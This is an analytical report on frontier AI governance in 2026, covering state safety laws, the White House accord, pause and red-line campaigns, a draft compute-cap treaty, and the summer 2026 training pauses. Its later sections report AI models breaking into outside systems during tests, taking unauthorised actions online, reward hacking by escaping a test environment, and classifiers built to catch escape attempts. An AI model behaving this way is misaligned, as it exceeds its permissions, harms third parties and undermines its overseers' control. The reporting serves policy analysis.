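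Illinois's law and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers, with monthly updates for the employee and quarterly reports to directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also credits Illinois with going beyond California here. New York has no whistleblower provisions, but its attorney general asked AI workers in September 2026 to report dangerous and potentially illegal activity.

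### Registration in New York

New York began registration on time. Governor Kathy Hochul said on 21 September 2026 that it would start in November, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported that the state opened its portal on 10 November. The governor set the November target. The statute gives only 1 January 2027, which is also the deadline for companies to register.

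A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current registration. The stated fine for failing to register is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year. A spokesperson would not explain how the state planned to enforce the requirement, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The regulator must publish a list of registered companies, so outsiders will be able to check for missing names.

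The regulator is DIGIT, a new office within the Department of Financial Services. Large developers fund it through a fee that California does not charge, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. DIGIT can consider adding reporting requirements by regulation, so New York could expand them without a new law. On 17 November the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI laws, and ten days later she was still recruiting lawyers for it.

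A state research centre at Binghamton University will test advanced models and help DIGIT review frameworks. But it can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* (2026), so it may be unable to settle disputes about an unreleased model.

### Lobbying and amendments

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, suggesting that the law would make every company explain how it assesses and reduces risks. The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project had sponsored the bill, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

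New York's bill had a harder time. Legislators passed it in June 2025, and Hochul proposed a weaker version after lobbying by the technology industry, as Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, reported. Her stated reason was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the original in December on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments in March. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes the earlier terms:

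| | Earlier terms | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Incidents to report | Included events that clearly raised the risk of critical harm | Mostly actual harm, or a model deceiving its developer |
| Scale of harm | 100 people or $1 billion | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion |
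| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The earlier spending test would have covered the start-up in the example above, and the earlier definition of an incident might have covered near misses. In return, the final law includes smaller catastrophes. New York had also considered independent audits, but legislators dropped them before these negotiations.

In EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, Hochul presented the result as a "unified benchmark" with California. Matching definitions save companies work and make it harder for developers to play one state off against another. The different deadlines for reporting incidents matter less than they appear to, because a company operating in both states will usually have to meet the 72-hour limit.

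### Pressure from Washington

Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after President Trump ordered federal agencies to act against state AI laws. Illinois passed its law despite strong opposition from the Trump administration, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws. Gallagher points out that the White House did not propose replacing them with federal requirements for safety frameworks, independent checks or minimum standards. If Congress agreed, American law would no longer require companies to follow their frameworks.

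California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Both California and New York can also let developers report incidents under a federal rule that is roughly as strict as their own, or stricter. For now, Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) calls the three state laws a de facto national standard. The firm adds that public concern about AI has helped elect large majorities in Congress that promise federal legislation. Developers preparing for 1 January do not know whether such a law would add to the states' rules or replace them.

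## The White House accord of 2026 and its first deadlines

While states were turning safety frameworks into law, the federal government settled for a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, leaders of six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. They promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord set no deadlines or penalties and named no enforcer. On 3 December, the companies and the administration added deadlines, the first of which is 31 December 2026.

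### What the companies signed

The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* gives the full title as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: A Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" here means AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump ordered federal agencies to use the new term on the same day. The promises therefore cover today's frontier models as well as any future system much smarter than people.

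The text fits on one page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
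- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of whether the controls work as intended.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The passage about hacking came after several accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude got into other organisations' systems without permission, Mascellino notes, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of their own. On a literal reading, the companies promised to put controls in place to prevent such incidents, so a single one would not necessarily break the accord.

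The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord leaves open whether governments should eventually make the four layers law, but commits the companies to them either way. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) compares the accord with the voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained in 2023. The law firm also notes that in June 2026 President Trump had ordered a voluntary system under which the government would examine frontier models before their release. Under the accord, a firm hired by the developer examines the models.

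### The dates added in December

On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of all six companies. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement on the meeting. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the passage on technical controls more fully.

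| Due | Step | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team | "Agreed" (Reuters' word) |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | "Agreed" (Reuters' word) |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | "Agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | "Committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | "Will aim" |

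Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, writes that the White House described the measures generally as ones the companies "will aim" to meet. In the passages that Reuters and Sputnik quote, those words apply only to the board committee. Oddly, the weakest promise is for the easiest step, since a company can call a committee meeting within days. Perhaps the company representatives did not want to make commitments on behalf of directors who were supposed to be independent of them.

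The White House gave no reason for the dates in those passages. The companies had 28 days to hire an auditor, whereas the Seoul signatories had almost nine months to write a framework. A company that had made no preparations would find it hard to choose an auditor and negotiate its access to secret systems in four weeks. But all six had known since September that they would need an auditor, so they probably accepted dates they already expected to meet. If so, most will be on time, but the dates will have changed their behaviour only a little.

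The order of the steps is also awkward. The auditor is due a month before the standards, so at first it may have no finished standards to audit against. The auditor could help write them, but it would then have to assess its own advice. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due, probably before any auditor has completed an assessment.

The accord sets no date for introducing the controls. The companies must announce by 31 December how and when they will introduce them, but they choose the timeline. Faisal points out that the accord also sets no date for finishing an audit. A company could meet every deadline by 1 February without having introduced any new controls.

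The December wording may also be narrower than the accord. In September the companies promised to monitor both the capabilities and the alignment of their models, but the roadmap is for controls that monitor alignment. This could be loose drafting, and the roadmaps will show whether the companies take it to exclude capabilities.

### What the auditor may see and publish

Neither the accord nor the December statement, as quoted, defines an independent auditor. The developer chooses the auditor and presumably pays it. The accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but American law limits what else those auditors may sell to them, and a regulator inspects the auditors of listed companies. Illinois will prohibit financial conflicts in its AI audits from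 2028, and in October 2026 California adopted laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors, Crowell & Moring reports. A signatory could choose an auditor that meets these rules.

The accord allows an "evaluator" as well as an auditor, so OpenAI might meet the requirement through one of the organisations it invited in November to carry out embedded assessments. The White House statement mentions only an auditor.

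The auditor's access matters at least as much as its independence. An auditor that reads only policies can confirm only that a company has a monitoring system on paper. To check that the system works, the auditor would need records of what the models did and which alerts staff ignored. Ideally, it could also stage an escape attempt to see whether anyone notices. The accord covers training as well as deployment, which suggests that the auditor should see unreleased models, but a company could dispute this.

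Even with full access, the auditor assesses whether the controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a company designs a monitor to catch half of all attempts to reach the open internet, and it catches 60%. The auditor could correctly report that the monitor works as intended, although 40% of attempts succeed.

The public may learn little about the results, because the roadmap is the only item in the table that the companies have to announce. They could form a team, hire an auditor and adopt standards without telling anyone outside. The auditor's reports go to the board committee. Reporters can ask each company on 1 January to name its auditor, but the accord doesn't require an answer.

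The administration has kept such arrangements private before. In August it told a few companies that it would not publish its framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). People in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer for a review they knew too little about. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy about it.

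If an audit finds a problem, the internal team is supposed to fix it and the board committee has to make sure that it does. The company has no deadline for the repair and no duty to stop training, delay a release or tell the government. A determined committee could still press for any of these, though it will have less influence if the company's founder has enough votes to replace its members.

A company that falsely told customers an auditor had approved its controls could face a deception claim from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). This risk gives companies a reason to publish nothing about the audit.

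### The task force and its report

Trump announced the task force, officially called the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Crowell & Moring lists four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They are to coordinate federal AI policy, consult groups ranging from AI companies to religious organisations, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

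The report is due on 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, instead counts from 15 October, when the task force adopted its charter, which would make the report due on 12 February. Either deadline would let the task force tell the public whether the six companies met their dates, but the earlier one would leave it a single day to check the January steps. Nobody has said that the report will cover compliance. It may also be late, since federal agencies missed all three March 2026 deadlines in Trump's order on state AI laws.

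At its October meeting, the task force also commissioned a study from the president's council of science advisers. The council will evaluate risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, risks from biology and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last topic is closest to the subject of the accord, and the council could use it to propose what an auditor should examine.

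The task force can also respond to incidents. Its first "action" came after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). But the accord gives the task force's leaders no power to punish a company for missing a date. Ferguson's agency has its own powers, but to use them it would have to show that a company had broken some other law.

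Faisal reports that the task force will deal with the six companies through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, rather than individually. This is efficient and ensures that all six hear the same thing. It would be a poor way to monitor compliance, because an industry group has little reason to tell the government that one of the companies is late.

### Six rivals with the same dates

In principle, giving six rivals the same deadlines should ease the collective action problem, as a common date seems to have done for safety frameworks around the Paris summit. No company has to be the only one paying for an auditor, or look worse than competitors that nobody has examined.

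The steps with dates are cheap compared with delaying a model. Suppose a developer earns $30 billion a year, pays $50 million a year for its audit, and expects its next model to raise revenue by 10%. Delaying that model for three months would cost it $750 million, or 15 times as much as the audit. These figures are invented, but the delay would cost less than the audit only if the audit were very expensive or the model commercially unimportant. A company faces pressure from rivals mostly when it has to decide whether to hold a model back, and the accord has no rule for that decision.

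Competition could also affect the choice of auditor. If one company hires a lenient firm and releases its models sooner, the others have a reason to do the same. Shared standards would limit this, and the companies have agreed to work on them. However, Crowell & Moring warns that joint standards may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. An agreement on how to test a monitoring system presumably carries less antitrust risk than an agreement on when to release a model, but the collective action problem is mainly about release.

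The companies' promises do not depend on one another. If xAI failed to hire an auditor, Google would still be committed to having one. That makes the promises firmer than the clauses that let Anthropic relax its safeguards when a competitor had weaker ones. But if one company drops out, the other five have no agreed response, and they may not find out, because only the roadmaps have to be public.

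### Companies outside the accord

No Chinese developer has signed. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed either, although both joined the Seoul pledge and published safety frameworks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a significant positive step" by the leaders of "every major American lab", which is accurate only if Microsoft and Amazon are not counted as major labs. The text refers to companies "training and deploying" frontier models. Crowell & Moring observes that far more companies deploy such models than train them, and that it is not yet clear whether the companies that deploy them will adopt the accord.

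The missing companies matter little for the December and January deadlines, because OpenAI will not lose customers to DeepSeek or Alibaba by forming an internal team. Their absence would matter much more if the accord later required companies to delay a model after a failed audit, since a developer outside the accord could use that time to catch up.

Zuckerberg also argued that several layers of audits and reviews should make people more confident that the technology will work as intended. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was more sceptical and summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That was a fair description of the September text, under which a company could have done nothing for a year without being late. Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*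 (2026), thought the December meeting added "heft". The dates do give outsiders specific questions to ask, though the companies still decide how much to tell them.

Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring describes as including many of the accord's principles, among them internal risk management and independent evaluation. A statute could define independence, require publication and set a penalty. It would also apply to companies outside the accord, though it could reach Chinese developers only through their business in the United States.

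## Calls for a pause, red lines or compute caps by a set date

The companies that signed the White House accord probably accepted dates they expected to meet. Campaigners and researchers outside the companies have asked for much more, but they have no power to make anyone comply. An open letter in March 2023 asked developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months. In September 2025 a campaign asked governments to reach an enforceable agreement on AI by the end of 2026. Two months later a research team published a draft treaty that would ban large training runs.

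### The six-month pause letter of 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a Future of Life Institute letter dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include everyone working on such models. If developers could not arrange it quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium.

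More than 1,100 people had signed the open letter by 29 March, including Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture (Kahn, 2023). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also signed. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), published by Mila, the research institute he directed, quotes the letter's complaint that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race".

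The signatories wanted developers and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols. This goal doesn't explain why they chose six months, since the Seoul signatories later had longer just to write their own policies. A short pause was probably easier to support than a long one, and the words "at least" left room for an extension.

Critics objected that nobody could say what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant before training a model. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023) described the pause as covering models "larger" than GPT-4. Size is easier to measure than power but only loosely related to it. OpenAI had also not disclosed GPT-4's size or training compute, so a competitor could not be sure whether the pause covered its next model.

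The letter did not propose a way to verify the pause either. Without inspections, a company that stopped would have had to trust its rivals' word. Rivals could also have used the time to catch up. Neither Stability AI nor Conjecture had a model comparable to GPT-4, so they had little to lose from a pause. The letter called for every developer to pause and for governments to step in if necessary, but a moratorium in one country would not have stopped developers in another.

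The institute stressed in the FAQ that the pause would not affect most AI research or any system already on the market. This made the request more reasonable, but it would also have let developers spend the six months improving their algorithms and then train a better model with the same compute.

No leading developer announced a pause in the six months after the letter, and no government imposed one. In July Musk launched xAI, his own AI company. That summer OpenAI also made its Superalignment pledge, and AI companies made the White House commitments. Three days before the six months ended, Anthropic made a promise to pause that was tied to capabilities instead of a date. The letter may have made such promises more attractive to companies, but this is hard to establish, and several were already working on safety policies.

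### Red lines by the end of 2026

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Its organisers, led by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it on 22 September 2025, around the opening of the UN General Assembly. A red line here is a use or behaviour of AI that must never be allowed.

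More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations backed the call at first, and it later had more than 300 people and 90 organisations behind it. Supporters include 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Some supporters work for companies that the red lines would restrain. They include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation, although it had missed its Seoul deadline.

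The campaign does not endorse particular red lines, which it leaves to scientists and diplomats, but it offers examples. Many build on something governments or experts have already said:

| Example of a red line | Precedent the campaign cites | What an inspector would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| No AI control over nuclear launches | Agreement between the US and Chinese leaders in 2024 | How a secret command system works |
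| No social scoring or mass surveillance | UNESCO recommendation of 2021, adopted by 193 states | How governments use their own systems |
| No deployment of AI that helps develop weapons of mass destruction | Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions | How much help is too much |
| No AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation | Consensus among senior Chinese and American scientists | What the model can do and who authorised it |
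| No AI that people cannot shut down at once after losing control | Universal Guidelines for AI, 2018 | Whether shutdown works when the model resists |

Other examples concern autonomous weapons, offensive hacking, large-scale manipulation, AI that pretends to be human, and the safety of children.

It would be much easier to agree on the wording of these red lines than on what they forbid. The line on self-improvement, for instance, allows anything a person explicitly authorises, so OpenAI could authorise its planned automated researcher to work on the next model without breaking it. A treaty would have to specify who may give permission and on what evidence, and developers would contest both.

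For enforcement, the organisers suggest a treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems and punish violations, and an international body that checks compliance. They compare this body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

The campaign chose 2026 because of how fast AI was advancing. It cites a 2024 evaluation by Google DeepMind in which experts forecast when AI systems would be able to copy themselves and spread across the internet unaided. They thought this could happen as early as late 2025, and their median forecast was 2027. An agreement at the end of 2026 would come just before the median date. This is a sensible way to work out when the world needs an agreement, but it doesn't take into account how long governments need to negotiate one.

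The campaign's own plan was more modest than its headline, because even if every step had succeeded, treaty talks would only have been starting at the end of 2026. The campaign hoped that states would endorse initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, and that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July would produce an outcome document with clear, verifiable ones. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing governments would launch them.

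Two months after the date of the Geneva dialogue, governments were still far from verifiable red lines. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which 22 political leaders endorsed. They asked for mandatory testing before deployment and for UN members to explore a new institution that would bring governments together when AI crossed defined capability thresholds. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the statement is not binding and does not define the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, although France holds the G7 presidency until the end of 2026 and had named AI safety a priority.

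Governments have struggled to agree even on non-binding texts. Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use* reports that 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain in February 2026 signed a pledge on military AI. The United States and China did not sign. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a vaguer document at earlier summits. An adviser to the process said some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments wanted responsible limits but feared restricting themselves more than their adversaries.

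Euronews reported on 24 November that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked countries for a global framework for managing AI risks within twelve months (*UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). The campaign's deadline of 31 December was then five weeks away, so he evidently did not expect a framework by that date. As of early December, governments have no agreement of the kind the campaign wanted, though the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI.

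### A treaty with a ceiling on training compute

The pause letter and the red lines campaign left the details to others. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafted the articles of a possible treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely.

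The draft regulates training runs by size:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Ban |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only |
| Less than 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |

The draft treaty's main limit, 10^24 FLOP, is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's, and neither of those thresholds is a ban. A training run of that size would cost about $700,000 at the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the limit, including DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 x 10^24 FLOP. Many of these models have public weights that nobody can withdraw, so the draft separately limits developing them further. The treaty's technical body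 could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but no one can reliably predict that before training. They set the compute limit slightly below the compute used for models near the frontier in August 2025 because they did not expect models of that size to be dangerous with the algorithms of the time, and they wanted a margin in case algorithms improved. They call their numbers best guesses. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have.

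An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The pause letter implied a cap too, at the level of GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2 x 10^25 FLOP to train, or 20 times the MIRI team's limit. A cap at GPT-4's level would have frozen the frontier where it was, with much less disruption, but the MIRI team's lower cap leaves more room for error. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, it would be about two years and nine months before a run at the lower cap could match what the higher cap allowed at the start. If it falls by a factor of ten each year, it would be less than 16 months.

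Because of this, the draft also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argue that without these restrictions a compute limit would stop working and monitoring would eventually have to extend to home computers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Compliance with the research restrictions would still be harder to verify than the location of a company's chips.

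### Finding and watching the chips

Each country would have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find and register every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, and to move them into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. At half their peak speed in a low-precision format, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore do small training runs but would need a long time to break the ban. If algorithms kept improving 3x a year, though, the safe size for an unmonitored cluster would shrink to about five chips after one year and fewer than two chips after two years.

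The draft relies on several kinds of verification:

- Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras at declared facilities, plus measurements of power use, heat and network traffic.
- Repeating some of the declared computations to check that operators described them honestly.
- Slower connections between chips, which still let people use existing models but make large-scale training impractical.
- Tracking new chips from the factory, which is feasible because a few companies dominate production.
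- Up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, as well as ordinary spying.

The treaty would be easiest to enforce against the largest data centres. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could find sites with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The treaty's limit of 16 chips is well below that. A determined government might hide many small clusters, although training one model across them would be slow and involve banned techniques.

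### Countries outside the treaty and changes to its limits

Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months, as long as the 2023 letter asked for, before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China might hold for a couple of years before a third country caught up. They therefore want nearly every state to join, and would give members access to AI chips and chip-making equipment as an incentive. Members would normally refuse to sell either to non-member countries.

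If any country tried to build superintelligence, whether or not it had joined the treaty, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters, and the remaining members could still attack it if it later resumed dangerous work.

This addresses the collective action problem more directly than any voluntary promise, but a government could use the treaty as a pretext for attacking a rival. The draft requires the attacker to publish its reasons and stop once the threat has gone, and it lets the governing council review the attack. But the council initially consists of the United States and China and acts only by consensus, so it would be unlikely to condemn an attack by either country.

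Requiring consensus also makes the compute limits hard to change. The head of the technical body can change them immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change expires after 30 days unless both countries approve it. Under the EU's procedure, by contrast, a new threshold takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The MIRI team's rule protects the treaty against pressure to raise the limits. But it also lets one country block a reduction, even if algorithms improved despite the restrictions and made a reduction necessary.

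The draft has no target date for signature. Its deadlines run from entry into force, and its stages, which start with transparency between the United States and China, have no dates. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist. Delay still matters because their limit gets looser every year that research continues.

### Naming a date before anyone has agreed

Negotiators tend to postpone difficult concessions while they still have time, so a deadline can force them to decide. The Seoul pledge offers some support for this, since five companies published frameworks within days of the Paris summit. But those companies had accepted the deadline, and each could finish its framework without a rival's consent. No government had accepted the red lines campaign's date. The campaign says it held six workshops in five countries within six months and dealt with diplomats from more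 than twenty countries. The date may have contributed to this pace, although an energetic campaign might have done as much without one.

Campaigners also have a reason to name a date that governments will probably miss. If self-replicating AI is likely by 2027, an agreement in 2032 would be too late, and a deadline that governments could easily meet would obscure this.

Missed dates have not obviously hurt the campaigners' credibility so far, although that is the usual objection to setting them. The 2023 letter produced no pause, yet tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. That statement makes lifting the ban conditional on broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, so it has no deadline to miss. Missed dates may do more harm to later deadlines, because governments that let the end of 2026 pass without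 consequences have less reason to take Guterres's twelve-month deadline seriously.

A deadline that is too short can also produce a weak agreement, because the quickest way to meet it is to leave out the thresholds and inspections. The red lines campaign allowed 15 months for a global agreement, while the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons, which the MIRI team used as a model, took two countries nine years of intermittent negotiation.

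For these reasons, the end of 2026 was a poor date for a working treaty but a reasonable one for the step the campaign planned, a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations. The Assembly can adopt such a resolution without Chinese or American consent, and a recorded vote would show which governments refuse to start negotiating. The lack of a finished treaty on 31 December will not show this, because even willing governments would probably have needed more time.

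## The training pauses of 2026 and the offers to match them

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each voluntarily stopped part of their training for a few weeks, after AI agents from both companies had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the whole industry slow down, and OpenAI offered to match the first step of his plan.

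### What OpenAI stopped in August

The pauses mostly concerned reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. A model may be able to run code or reach a network during this stage, so a capable one can do damage long before its release.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped all research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned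 RL run on hold for longer.

OpenAI's slowdown of Astra is a rare case of a threshold commitment visibly slowing a company down. On 7 August, OpenAI said it would slow development of the model until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). At that point OpenAI only suspected that Astra had reached the threshold, and it took more than three weeks to conclude that it had. A White House official said OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily.

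OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company now isolates risky work from the internet more strictly, and automated monitors watch RL that involves tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if the monitors raise a top-priority alert that staff cannot show to be false within 30 minutes. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

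Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued during the pause, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI said the new safeguards had come at "great cost" but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the compute used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, excluding the cost of the delay.

When OpenAI restarted training, it published results from a test it had built from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. The test included decoy systems that a model could attack instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. This is encouraging evidence about Astra, but the restarted run was for future versions of it, and further training could change how they behave. OpenAI described the conditions the run had to meet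 but did not publish an outside check that it had met them.

### Anthropic's pause, and an earlier freeze

Anthropic disclosed its pause on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It paused because of the three break-ins it had reported on 30 July and a UK AI Security Institute test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks it also stopped using higher-risk RL environments, the sets of tasks and scoring software in which a model trains.

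During that time it built a classifier to detect escape attempts and adapted the classifier so that training would not reward a model for evading it. Most RL had resumed by the end of August. Some environments stayed off until staff could review them by hand, and others until an updated classifier was ready.

Anthropic had already slowed itself down once that year, before the incidents became public. In April it froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for faults that included rewarding a model for cheating. To study the effects of such faults, the company later trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems to get a high score. Anthropic's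 released models did not behave as badly in the same simulations.

The freeze shows that a company can accept some delay even when no public embarrassment has prompted it. But tasks that reward cheating also produce worse products, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to fix them.

| Pause | How it ended | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RL on its latest models for deployment | After two weeks, with work on safeguards under way | Nothing until OpenAI announced it afterwards |
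| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | By condition, on 28 August | A published list of new safeguards |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | By condition, one group at a time | Anthropic's own account, published once most work had resumed |
| OpenAI: a broader pause announced in September | By condition, when OpenAI is confident in added safeguards | Little, because OpenAI judges its own confidence |

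In every case the company decided when to stop, what counted as safe enough and when to start again.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has fully ended the September pause. It has probably resumed at least some of the work, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and ITPro reported that month that METR would assess alignment and monitoring with a focus on OpenAI's largest RL run. But OpenAI may have done most of Astra's training before the pause, and neither the release nor the report shows what OpenAI had to demonstrate before restarting.

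### Whether rivals slowed down

There is little sign that any company slowed down because a competitor had. The day after OpenAI's August announcement, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require such a pause. Twelve days later Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own, becoming the second leading laboratory to do so (Nolan, 2026). If Anthropic stopped soon after 30 July and resumed several weeks later, its pause was probably still running, or had only just ended, when it stated that position.

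The two pauses therefore overlapped, but neither company paused to match the other. OpenAI's disclosure of its incident affected Anthropic more than OpenAI's pause did. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests, which led it to report the three break-ins, and convinced it to strengthen its test environments.

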